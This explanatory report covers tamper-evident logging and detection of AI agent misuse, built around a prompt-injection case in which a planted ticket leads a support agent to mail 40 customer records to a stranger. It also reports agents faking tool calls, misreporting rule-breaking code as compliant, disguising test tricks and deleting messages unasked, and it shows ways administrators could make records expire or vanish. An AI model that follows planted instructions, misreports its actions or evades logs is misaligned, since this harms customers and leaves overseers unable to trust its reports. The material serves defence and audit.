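|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed only changes to the last event, because no later event holds its hash. The tree detected those changes because the recorder had already stored the batch's hashes when it closed the batch. Each branch of a fork is a sound log, so only comparison with an anchor from the original could reveal the fork.

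These figures follow from the design and are weak evidence of how often real tampering would succeed. The chain's detection rate of nine out of ten probably overstates its chance of catching an intruder, because he can choose which entry to tamper with and would probably choose the last. The simulated tampering also cannot have included recomputing the later hashes, or the chain alone would have caught none of the edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that catching someone who takes over the host and then cuts off the end of the log requires copies kept elsewhere. The tests do show that the program performs its checks correctly, which matters because a mistake in the code could make them useless.

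The overhead was small. The protection and the eight fields together added about 27 microseconds per event, raising the median from 20.3 for a plain log to 47.6 for the full system. The chain and tree took up only 36 of the 512 bytes in each entry. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder then closed a batch and signed the anchor, which it could do in the background. These logs were also synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from a real programming agent showed the same pattern, with an increase of about 14 microseconds.

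### Where to anchor a checkpoint

An anchor is only as convincing as the party that holds it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four kinds of anchor with having none.

| Anchor | Whom or what one must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The company | Nothing, but outsiders cannot rely on the log | The company |
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Whose key counts | Anyone with the public key |
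| Transparency log | The operator of that log | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof |
| Timestamping service | The operator of the service | Which service to use | Anyone with its certificate |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Nothing, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues | Anyone with the proof |

A signed digest is a file of hashes that the log's operator signs at regular intervals. Amazon supplies these to customers of CloudTrail, which records activity in its cloud service. They help a customer that suspects its own staff, but not one in a dispute with Amazon. A transparency log is a public Merkle tree, of the kind used for website certificates, to which an outside operator would add the company's checkpoint. A timestamping service signs the checkpoint's hash together with the time. With either a transparency log or a timestamping service, the company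 can no longer alter its log undetected on its own, though it might with the operator's help. Witnesses reduce that risk for a transparency log.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly, so no single party can rewrite it. A log's hash published on one is most useful when two companies' agents have dealt with each other, something has gone wrong, and the companies never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Neither company has to trust the other's server or signing key, and the hash remains available if one of them goes out of business.

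Cost is a weaker objection to anchoring than it used to be. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 test transactions and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100. The projected cost was $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum. With batches of ten, which leave fewer events unprotected at any moment, the costs rose to $68,850 and $22.95. These projections assume particular fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate.

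A blockchain anchor holds only a 32-byte hash and a few details such as the time, so if the company loses or withholds the log, the hash proves only that some log existed. A verifier also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. The company announces this in a separate statement, so the parties still have to agree on which account counts, and a dishonest company could anchor two logs from two accounts and reveal whichever one suited it. It could also delay anchoring until it had edited the log, unless somebody watched for late anchors. Many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage there would lengthen the period when the log is unprotected. Finally, the timing and number of anchors are permanently public, so competitors might be able to infer how busy a company's agents are.

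Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits. They accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where the parties have already chosen an auditor, though they did not test a blockchain against the alternatives. Ana's company can name an auditor before any dispute with its customers or a regulator. A timestamping service and an outside auditor acting as witness would therefore serve it well, and it would gain little from a blockchain.

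### Entries that were wrong or missing from the start

All these methods compare a log with an earlier state of the same log, so they cannot detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. A recorder inside the agent's software can write a false entry without any intruder if it receives a false report. If the software had reported event 6 as an email to Ana's manager, the false address would have a valid hash and a place in the tree, and a witness would have signed for it.

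These methods also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder. If event 6 had never been recorded, the log would still be a valid chain of seven entries. The links between batches in the Flight Recorder reveal when a whole batch is missing, but not when an event was never added to a batch.

An outside timestamp has a similar limit. If a witness received a checkpoint covering event 6 at 10:43, the entry existed by then, but the timestamp doesn't prove that the mail left at 10:42:07. A company could invent a morning's log and have it timestamped at 2 p.m. Requiring checkpoints on a fixed schedule makes this much harder. In the Hacker News discussion, brian_kuan pointed out that a missed checkpoint is visible. If the witness expects one every minute, the company would have to falsify event 6 before 10:43, when nobody there knew yet that anything had gone wrong.

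## Where to keep the log, who controls it and for how long

A witness holds only a hash, so it can show that someone deleted event 6 but can't restore the entry. If Ana's company wants the entry to survive, it needs a copy that nobody can delete early. Protecting that copy depends on custody, meaning who holds the log and what each person or program may do to it.

### Dividing the permissions

The log should be in a different account from the agent, with different administrators. On a cloud service, an account owns the data and pays the bill, and its administrators can usually change everything in it. If the agent and the log share an account, an intruder who becomes an administrator to reach the customer database can reach the log too. Within the log's own account, the company can divide the permissions like this:

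| Who | Add entries | Read entries | Delete before the set date | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | No |
| Recorder | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reviewer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Log administrator | No | No | No | Yes |

The recorder has write-only access to the log because the only earlier data it needs is the latest hash, which it can store itself. An intruder who took over a recorder with read access would find details of every customer the agent had looked up.

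Not every reviewer needs to see the whole log. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, someone with the ordinary role for viewing logs cannot see the default store's records of who accessed which data. Seeing those records requires a second role, Private Logs Viewer. The company could give Ana's manager the ordinary role and its security investigators Private Logs Viewer.

A separate account does not protect the log from senior managers who control both accounts. The company can send a copy to an outside auditor, but the auditor then holds customers' data. The company can encrypt the copy and keep the only key so that the auditor cannot read the data, but it could then make the copy useless by destroying the key.

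### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. Amazon S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers this as Object Lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, which differ in who can override the lock.

In compliance mode, no user can overwrite or delete a locked file before its retention period ends, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can shorten that period or switch the file to the weaker mode either. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account.

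In governance mode, users with the s3:BypassGovernanceRetention permission can delete the file or change its lock if their request includes a header that asks for the override. The S3 web console adds this header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete the log there as if it had no lock.

Compliance mode is the right choice for an audit log, but it makes mistakes hard to fix. If somebody types 4,000 days instead of 400, or the recorder saves passwords by accident, the company cannot shorten the retention period or delete the files before it ends. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first. A company can also set a minimum and maximum retention period for each bucket, the container that holds the files.

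The minimum matters because a retention period set on an individual file overrides the bucket's default. Even with a 400-day default, an intruder who controls the recorder can upload new log files with a one-day period if the recorder is allowed to set retention periods.

The lock also applies to only one version of a file. If an administrator uploads an altered log under the same name as the locked original, S3 keeps both versions, but a reviewer who opens the file by name will get the altered one. An ordinary request to delete the file also appears to succeed. S3 keeps the original in storage but adds a delete marker, so the original is no longer the current version. Reviewers should therefore list every version of each log file and find out why any second version exists, though it may come from a recorder that repeated an upload.

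Once the company suspects misuse, it needs to keep the relevant files past their normal retention date. It can place a legal hold, which has no end date, but anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them. Extending the retention period is safer, because in compliance mode nobody can shorten it.

### What an administrator could still do

Compliance mode protects files already in storage, but an administrator could still switch off the recorder, stop it from logging the customer database, or send new entries elsewhere.

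A less obvious way for an administrator to get rid of records is to set a short retention period in advance. Microsoft's *audit log retention policies* explains that in Microsoft 365, the office suite, an administrator with the right role can create a custom policy that overrides the default period. The policy can cover one user and one kind of activity, and with the right subscription it can keep records for as little as seven days. Someone who planned to misuse an agent's mailbox could create such a policy first, and the records of the misuse would expire a week after each event. Creating the policy afterwards would not work, because a new policy does not change records that Microsoft has already stored. Reviewers can list the custom policies and compare them with those the company approved.

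An administrator who controls the encryption key can do more damage, since destroying the key makes even a locked file unreadable. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends protecting audit logs with keys that the customer manages. This lets the company control who can read the log, but whoever manages the key can also make the log unreadable. The log's administrator should therefore not manage the key, and neither the administrator nor the key manager should be able to close the account alone.

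### CloudTrail's signed digests

CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, delivers its log files to an S3 bucket that the customer chooses, and its signed digests help the customer to detect changes to them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how:

1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of every log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it creates a digest file that lists the last hour's log files and their hashes.
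3. It adds the signature of the previous digest file, if there is one.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key and delivers it to the bucket. The customer can check the signature with the matching public key.

If an administrator at Ana's company edits the log file that covers 10:42, its hash no longer matches the one in the 11:00 digest. The administrator can't sign a replacement digest because they don't have the private key. If they delete the 11:00 digest, the 12:00 digest still contains its signature. The digests also let a reviewer distinguish an hour when CloudTrail delivered no log files from one whose files somebody deleted.

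CloudTrail stores the digests in a separate folder of the same bucket as the log files, so someone who can empty the bucket can delete both. AWS suggests protecting the digests with MFA Delete, which requires a second proof of identity before a deletion. Object Lock in compliance mode would be stronger because it also stops people who have that second proof.

Customers must also run the check themselves. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new trails (the settings that deliver these logs), but this only produces the digests. The AWS command-line tool compares the digests with the log files, but only in the place where CloudTrail delivered them. A company that later moves its logs to another account has to write its own program to check them. It can avoid this by having CloudTrail deliver the logs to that account from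 the start, since one bucket can receive logs from several accounts.

### Accesses that the services do not record by default

A locked and signed log can still lack an entry for event 4. CloudTrail classes operations on the data itself as "data events", and AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail does not log these by default and that logging them costs extra. They include reading a file in S3, reading a record in the DynamoDB database, publishing a message through a notification service, and calls to agents and tool gateways on Amazon's Bedrock platform. If the company stored its customer records in DynamoDB and kept the default settings, CloudTrail would have no entry for the agent's query or for anyone reading the audit log in its S3 bucket.

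Google Cloud has a similar gap. It disables Data Access logs by default, except for its BigQuery database, because they can be very large. These logs record calls to Google's MCP servers, which give agents access to Google's services through a common protocol. Google does record by default the requests it denies for violating a security policy. These defaults help detect an attacker whose requests are repeatedly denied, but they are poorly suited to detecting a confused deputy, whose requests all succeed.

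The activity log in Microsoft's Azure cloud records changes to resources, such as the creation of a virtual machine, but typically not reads. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* explains that requests to a database appear in separate resource logs, which Azure gathers only after the customer sets up collection.

A large company can reasonably decide that recording every read costs too much, but cost does not justify leaving out the customer database. AWS lets customers select data events by resource and type of operation, so Ana's company could pay to log reads of only the customer table and the audit log. It has to set this up before the misuse happens, because none of these services can add the missing entries later.

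### How soon records disappear

Firewall logs of connections to AI services are usually the first records to disappear in incidents involving shadow AI (AI tools that employees use without approval), according to Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue. These logs are often the clearest evidence of what left the company and when, but they are frequently gone by the time a client calls LevelBlue, she says in Help Net Security's July 2026 interview, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*.

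Clients have told LevelBlue on numerous occasions, three days after a request for logs, that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Evidence that exists only in the memory of the employee's computer can be even more fragile, because anything the employee does next may overwrite it. Wityak doesn't count the cases of missing logs, and companies that need outside help may keep worse records than most. But Hugging Face had a similar problem after the July attack. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recording package discussed in *halo-record*, points out that by Hugging Face's own account, it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

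Default settings explain some of these losses. The next table gives the current retention periods for the main cloud and office logs, with figures from Microsoft's two pages, AWS and Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*.

| Log | What it covers | Default retention | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Management events, such as changes to settings | 90 days | Set up a trail to keep copies for longer |
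| Google Cloud, "_Required" store | Administrators' changes and system events | 400 days | Nothing |
| Google Cloud, "_Default" store | Data access, if switched on, and requests denied by policy | 30 days | 1 to 3,650 days for a project |
| Azure activity log | Changes to resources | 90 days | Export entries and keep them for up to 12 years |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, most activities | User and administrator actions | 180 days | 7 days to 10 years, depending on the licence |
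| Microsoft 365 audit log, E5 users | Mail, files and sign-ins | 1 year | As above |

Google's cloud keeps records of an administrator changing a setting for 400 days, but it keeps records of an agent reading customer data for only 30 days, if it logs them. Reads produce more records, which explains the shorter period, but an investigator of event 4 would need those records.

Microsoft's longer period depends on the licence of the user whose action created the record. A company that gives its agent a separate account, so that the logs distinguish its actions from Ana's, should check that account's licence. Otherwise Microsoft might keep Ana's records for a year and the agent's for 180 days.

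A company that sends its own agent logs to a cloud service may meet other limits. Google Cloud limits ordinary log entries to about 256 kibibytes, so a full copy of what the model read may not fit. It also discards, without returning an error, any entry that is already older than the retention period when it arrives. If a recorder lost its connection for five weeks and then sent its saved entries to a store with 30-day retention, Google would discard the oldest ones.

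### How long is long enough

The retention period has to cover the detection delay, because an investigator can only use what still exists on the day somebody notices. Suppose the misuse continues and each day brings the same chance p that someone notices it. The probability that nobody has noticed after n days is

```
P(T > n) = (1 − p)ⁿ
```

where T is the detection delay. With p = 4%, the misuse is still unnoticed after 30 days with probability 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. The company would need 74 days to have a 95% chance of noticing, because 0.96⁷⁴ is the first value in the series below 5%.

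If the log keeps entries for n days, the same formula gives the chance that the first traces are deleted before anyone looks for them. The table adds a daily chance of 0.57%, which corresponds to the median delay of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage and for North Korean IT workers.

| Daily chance of noticing | 30 days kept | 90 days kept | 180 days kept | 400 days kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
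| 4% | 29% | 2.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 40% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 0.57% | 84% | 60% | 36% | 10% |

If a company has a 1% chance each day of discovering an incident and keeps its log for 30 days, the entries from the start of the incident will usually be gone by the time it is discovered. The company may still have later entries, so it can stop the agent, but it may not be able to find the ticket that started the leak or list every customer it should warn.

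The constant daily chance of discovery is a rather optimistic simplification, because some agents are much harder to catch than others. Suppose half of a company's agents have a daily chance of 1.9% and the other half 0.1%. The average is still 1%, but after 180 days 43% of the misuse is unnoticed rather than 16%, and nearly all of it involves the agents that are hard to catch. The formula also assumes that the misuse continues. If Ana's agent leaks data only once, there is no new misuse to notice on later days, and the chance of discovery probably falls as people forget that morning.

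Preserving the evidence takes time too. If the company needs three days to locate the log, 30 days of retention effectively becomes 27. With p = 4%, that raises the chance of losing the first traces from 29% to 33%. Someone should therefore be able to extend the retention of the relevant files on the day the company first suspects misuse, even if nobody yet knows what happened.

A company would do well to keep entries about customer data and outgoing mail for at least 400 days. Storage costs little, since a million entries a week at 512 bytes each come to about 27 gigabytes a year. The stronger objection to keeping entries that long is that the log contains information about people.

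### Long retention and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. If one of the 40 customers makes a valid erasure request on day 50, but Ana's company has locked the file in write-once storage for 400 days, nobody can remove that customer's details until the lock expires.

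The simplest remedy is to lock less data. The company can keep the short entries for 400 days and most of the full content for perhaps 90. It can also remove personal details before the recorder writes an entry. The package in *halo-record* stores hashes and redacted summaries of the values an agent passes to its tools. It finds passwords and personal data by matching common formats, so it might remove a card number but miss a sentence in which a customer mentions her illness.

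The company can also encrypt each entry and later destroy the key. The locked file stays where it is, and its hash still fits the chain, but nobody can read it. How well this works depends on where the keys come from. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive theirs in two steps, using HKDF, a standard function for computing new keys from an existing one:

```
Kₜ   = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)
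```

Deleting the key for event 6 does not make the event unreadable, because anyone with the batch key Kₜ can recompute the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy the batch key or re-wrap it, which means encrypting it under a new key. Destroying the batch key would make every event in the batch unreadable, unless the company first saved the other events' keys separately. Under the first formula, anyone with the master secret can also recompute the batch key, so the company would have to destroy that secret as well. It should therefore replace the secret regularly to limit how much of the log depends on it.

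Giving every entry its own random key is simpler. A key takes 32 bytes, so a million of them need 32 megabytes, and the company can destroy one without affecting the rest. But the keys must be kept in storage that permits deletion, so an administrator who wants to hide event 6 can destroy its key instead of the entry. Reviewers would see that the entry existed but could not read it. To prevent this, the company can require two people to approve each destruction, impose a waiting period, and record who asked for it and why.

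It is uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does, and think the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy, and whether the details that remain readable can still be linked to a person. The time of an email and a trace ID might be enough to identify a customer if another system holds the same ID.

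Deleting everything early is not safe either, because the GDPR also requires security measures appropriate to the risk. Wityak expects a regulator to ask after an incident whether the company took the measures within its power. She advises writing down why the company lacks a control, what protects the data in the meantime, and when the company will reconsider. A similar note would help defend a retention period. She warns that if a company documents that a control is necessary and then doesn't introduce it, the document can count against the company with both its insurer and the regulator.

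### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties apply unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

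These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only answers support tickets would probably not be high-risk, but the recruiter's system that scores CVs would be.

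A company that keeps its agent's logs in a cloud service cannot rely on the default settings to meet the six-month minimum. Google's default of 30 days is far too short, and even 180 days falls slightly short, because six calendar months contain at least 181 days. The legal minimum may also be too short for an investigator. If a company has a 1% chance of detecting misuse each day, a six-month log would have lost the first traces by the time of detection in about 16% of cases.

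Private standards may require more. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and security of AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask about it. His own package provides this kind of logging, so he has an interest in the demand for it. The package gives an assessor a log to check, but *halo-record* makes clear that running it does not certify anyone.

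## How to find misuse in the log

A log shortens the detection delay only if somebody searches it, as the Medicare case showed. The search is difficult because each entry for Ana's agent looks normal on its own. Most of the methods below compare entries with one another, with Ana's request or with the agent's past behavior. All of them are meant to raise the daily chance that someone notices the misuse.

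### Sequence rules

A sequence rule flags a task in which certain events happen in a certain order. When an injection leads to a data leak, the agent reads text from an outsider, then reads sensitive data, then sends data out. A program can look for this order under every trace ID:

```
a = first read of text written by an outsider     (event 3)
b = first read of customer data after a           (event 4)
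c = first message to an outside address after b   (event 6)
flag the task if a, b and c all exist
```

Ana's task matches the rule, so the program could flag it seconds after the mail left. The attacker can't avoid the rule by rephrasing the planted text, because the rule doesn't check the wording. Someone must first have labelled which tools return outsiders' text, which data are sensitive and which tools can send data out. If the agent could also open web pages, the attacker could make it put the records into a web address, as in ShadowLeak, and a rule that covered only mail would miss this.

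The two reads can also happen in the opposite order, so a safer rule accepts either. If the agent had looked up the customers before it opened the ticket, their records would already have been in the model's context when it read the instruction. An agent with a memory can also read an instruction on Monday and follow it on Thursday under another trace ID, much as Ash kept a link to a document that an outsider edited later. The company could apply the rule to everything an agent did in a week, but then nearly every week would match.

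The rule's main weakness is false alarms. When Ana asks the agent to answer a ticket, it reads the ticket, looks up the customer and mails a reply, which is the forbidden sequence. The company can prevent many of these alarms by flagging the task only if the mail also contains a record that does not belong to the recipient. The full entry for event 6 holds the recipient and the customers' account numbers, so a program can compare r.cole@outside.example with the addresses on the 40 accounts. Ordinary replies would pass, except those to customers who write from a second address. The rule would still catch the leak of a single customer's record to a stranger.

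### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares two accounts of the same work, and it helps only if the accounts are independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an agent that matches purchase orders with invoices and delivery receipts, and reports exceptions. If the agent certifies its own work each month, nothing ties its account to what happened. The paper gives no better grade when an audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the matching on the provider's logs. It gives a better grade when an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed program, using signed tool calls from a witnessed log. The paper supports these grades with argument, not an experiment, but they fit the earlier point about recorders that fail together.

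Ana's company can compare three accounts of the agent's actions: the closing message in event 8, the trace kept by the agent's own software, and the logs of the tool gateway and mail gateway. A program can list every action in the gateways' logs that sent, changed or deleted something, then check whether the closing message includes it. The message includes closing the ticket but not sending an email, so the program flags event 6. It should ignore reads, such as event 4, because nobody expects a short message to list every look-up. Closing messages are free text, so the company needs either a language model to read them or software that returns a structured list of actions with each message.

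A mismatch in the other direction means the agent reported something that did not happen, as Ash did when it claimed to have deleted a secret. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a finding from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls. A reviewer with only those transcripts would have believed the faked calls, but the gateway's log would have had no matching entries.

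The same paper reports an experiment in which agents could pass programming tests by ignoring the specification. They could not alter the logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. In 33% of the solutions, the agent had disguised a special-case trick as a general rule. Reconciliation would not expose the disguise, because the report and the log both record that the agent wrote the code. Only someone who reads the code can find the trick.

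Agents are often more open in their reasoning than in their reports. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which an agent broke a rule by recommending an uncertified supplier. In 96.0% of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, and in the other 4.0% it cited only cost, quality or delivery. Searching the agent's trace is therefore an easy way to find oversteps. It's less promising for finding injections, because an agent that mistakes planted text for a genuine instruction may see no rule to mention.

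Comparing the log with the agent's closing message won't reveal misuse that the agent reports openly. "Ticket closed and customer list sent as requested" agrees with every log, though Ana would probably notice the problem herself. The company would do better to compare the log with her request as well. She asked for a summary and for the ticket to be closed, and neither requires an email. The same comparison would have caught the agent that deleted messages when its user had asked only for advice. To make this comparison, a person or a program must work out which actions a request calls for.

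### Provenance checks

A provenance check traces where a value in an action came from. For event 6, the most important value is the recipient's address. A program can search for r.cole@outside.example in Ana's request and in everything the agent read before it sent the mail. If the address appears in ticket 5127 but not in the request, an outsider supplied it.

That alone does not prove misuse, because an honest customer also supplies the address for a reply. A plain text search also misses the address if the planted paragraph spells it out in words and leaves the agent to assemble it. Two systems from 2026 go further, but both are designed to block an action before the tool carries it out, not to search old logs.

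*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to state the source of every value it passes to a tool, and whether it copied, derived or generated that value. Each action then goes through up to three checks.

1. A classifier examines the pattern of sources and earlier calls, without interpreting what the documents say, and answers "allow", "block" or "ambiguous". One version is a statistical model trained on past runs, and another combines eleven hand-written tests.
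2. For ambiguous actions, a lookup allows values that appeared in earlier legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source.
3. A language model compares anything still unresolved with the user's request.

Event 6 should fail by the third check. The address came from an outsider's text, the company had never used it, and Ana did not ask for any mail. A list of approved addresses would not be enough. In one test case, the user wanted to email a woman named Lily in some tasks, while in others the instruction to email her came from an injection, so a list would have to allow both or block both.

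The system performed much better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones:

| Classifier | Test data | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Hand-written tests | Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Statistical model | A benchmark not used to fit it | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Hand-written tests | A benchmark not used to fit them | 95.0% | 20.9% |

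The abstract gives better figures, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, but these come from rules that the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. Wang and colleagues also list the work as a preprint without peer review. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the false alarms on the unfamiliar benchmark partly to its requests, which leave every detail to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". They consider such requests unrealistic, but support desks routinely handle requests of this kind, such as "answer this ticket".

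Another weakness is that the language model driving the agent reports the sources, so an injection could influence those reports. Agent-Sentry checks them against the documents but still partly depends on them. Someone reviewing a log afterwards can rely on them less by searching the stored ticket and tool results directly.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares two graphs. The first is a plan, which a language model makes from the user's request and the list of tools. The plan lists the calls the task needs and which tool may supply each critical value. The model sees none of the material the agent reads, so planted text can't influence the plan. The second graph records what the agent did. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a planted hotel listing recommends a fraudulent flight code. The agent calls the right booking tool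 with that code, but the plan accepts flight codes only from the flight search, so comparing the graphs reveals the mismatch.

For Ana's request, the plan would be to read and close one ticket. The checker might accept event 4 as a harmless extra step, but it should flag event 6 as unrelated to the task. The system, called AuthGraph, was tested with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and cut successful attacks from 40% to 1% on one benchmark and from 39% to 2% on another. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79% to 76% and from 53% to 51%. Those falls give only a rough idea of the false-alarm rate, because a task can fail for other reasons or recover after a wrongly blocked step. Without the check on sources, attacks succeeded 18% of the time, so that check adds a good deal of protection beyond checking which tools the agent used.

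The planner can't plan some requests in advance. If a user asks the agent to reply to urgent emails, the planner has to see the emails before it can extend the plan, and it may add only calls from a list set beforehand. Wang, Li and Tian exclude requests such as "do what the email says", because the user has chosen to trust the email. They also exclude attacks that corrupt the proper source. For example, if Ana asked the agent to answer the ticket, the sender's address would be a proper source for the recipient, even though the attacker is the sender.

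Running either system on a log would not stop any actions, but a false alarm would take a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of interrupting someone's work. Speed would also matter less, since the 4.6 seconds AuthGraph adds to each task are irrelevant when the check runs overnight. The log would need to hold the full ticket and the arguments of each call, because neither method can trace an address using only hashes.

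### Baselines

A baseline describes how an agent normally behaves, so a program can flag departures from it. If Ana's agent had read at most six customer records per ticket over its last 10,000 tickets, the 40 records in event 4 would stand out. Other useful measures are the number of outside recipients, the tools used for each kind of request, and the amount of data sent. A list of previous recipients would help little here, because a support desk writes to new people every day.

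This method doesn't require anyone to foresee how the misuse will happen, and it can reveal some oversteps too. But it misses an attacker who stays within the normal range, for instance by planting text in 40 tickets and using each to take one record. It also treats misuse as normal if it began before the company started measuring. When the company replaces the model behind the agent, the agent's habits may change suddenly and set off many alarms. Building a new baseline is sensible, but someone should check the first few weeks' activity by another method.

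### Canary records

A canary record is fake data that nobody should have a reason to access, such as an invented customer in the database. Any task that reads it is worth investigating. This works only if the database logs reads, which cloud services often don't do by default, and the company ignores reads by legitimate bulk jobs such as backups.

Whether event 4 would touch a canary depends on how many there are. If a share s of the records are fake and the agent reads k records at random, the chance of reading at least one canary is

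```
1 − (1 − s)ᵏ
```

If 1% of the records are fake, an attacker who reads 40 records at random has a 33% chance of reading at least one fake. Raising the share to 5% increases the chance to 87%, but the company would then have to keep many fake customers out of its invoices and statistics. An attacker who copies the whole table will always hit a fake record, but this method can't detect one who looks up only a single named customer.

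Each fake customer can also have an email address that the company controls and uses for nothing else. A message to that address shows that somebody has obtained the record, even if the data left through a provider's servers and the company's own logs don't show the leak. The message may arrive months after the leak, or never.

The economist Joshua Gans has argued that canaries may also deter misuse, because AI agents that fear getting caught will be more careful if fake records might exist. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which quotes him, models a known risk of detection and notes that uncertainty about whether a trap exists does not in general have the same effect. Ana's agent had no such fear because it was following what it took for instructions, so its company should judge canaries by what they detect.

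### Four versions of the leak

The table below changes details of Ana's case to show where the methods differ. Throughout, the agent's closing message is as brief as event 8, the logs are complete, and 1% of the customer records are canaries.

| Method | 40 records mailed to a stranger (event 6) | One record mailed from each of 40 tickets | Another customer's record included in a reply Ana requested | Three old tickets deleted unasked, with no outsider |
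|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence rule that checks who owns the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reconciliation with the closing message | Yes | Yes | No, since the message mentions a reply | Yes |
| Source of the recipient's address | Yes | Yes | No, since the reply goes to the ticket's sender | No |
| Baseline of records read per task | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canary records | 33% chance | 33% chance over all 40 | 1% chance | No |

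The sequence rule is the best method for finding leaks because it uses a fact about the business, that customers should receive only their own records. It is useless for finding the deletions. A company that can use only two methods should probably choose this rule to find leaks and reconciliation to find most actions the agent fails to mention.

### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Let p be the share of tool calls that are misuse, r the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

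```
precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))
```

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a month and 20 of them are misuse. A detector that catches 95% of misuse and falsely flags 0.5% of harmless calls raises 19 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.4%. To reach 50% precision on its own, it could raise only 19 false alarms in a million calls.

A second check on the flagged calls helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each remaining alarm.

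| Checks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 836 hours |
| Second check keeps 1% of false alarms | 18 | 50 | 26% | 11 hours |
| Second check keeps half of false alarms | 18 | 2,500 | 0.7% | 420 hours |

The last row shows what happens when the two checks are not independent. For example, checks against baselines for records read and data sent would both flag the same large but legitimate mailing. The source of an address and the ownership of a record are separate facts, so checks on them are more likely to err in different cases. Adding the second check means missing one more misuse out of 20.

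Measurements on real detectors give similar results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, its precision (the share of alerts that are true) would fall to 0.4%. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, so a vendor's figure means little unless the vendor describes the harmless runs used in the test.

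*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared several methods on the same simulated logs. Fixed patterns, or signatures, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found nothing, a model of event sequences found 4%, baselines found 7%, and a method that combined signals and gave rare ones more weight found 49%. The simulation covered attacks by people and software of many kinds, not only agents, but the results support combining weak signals over relying on any one of them.

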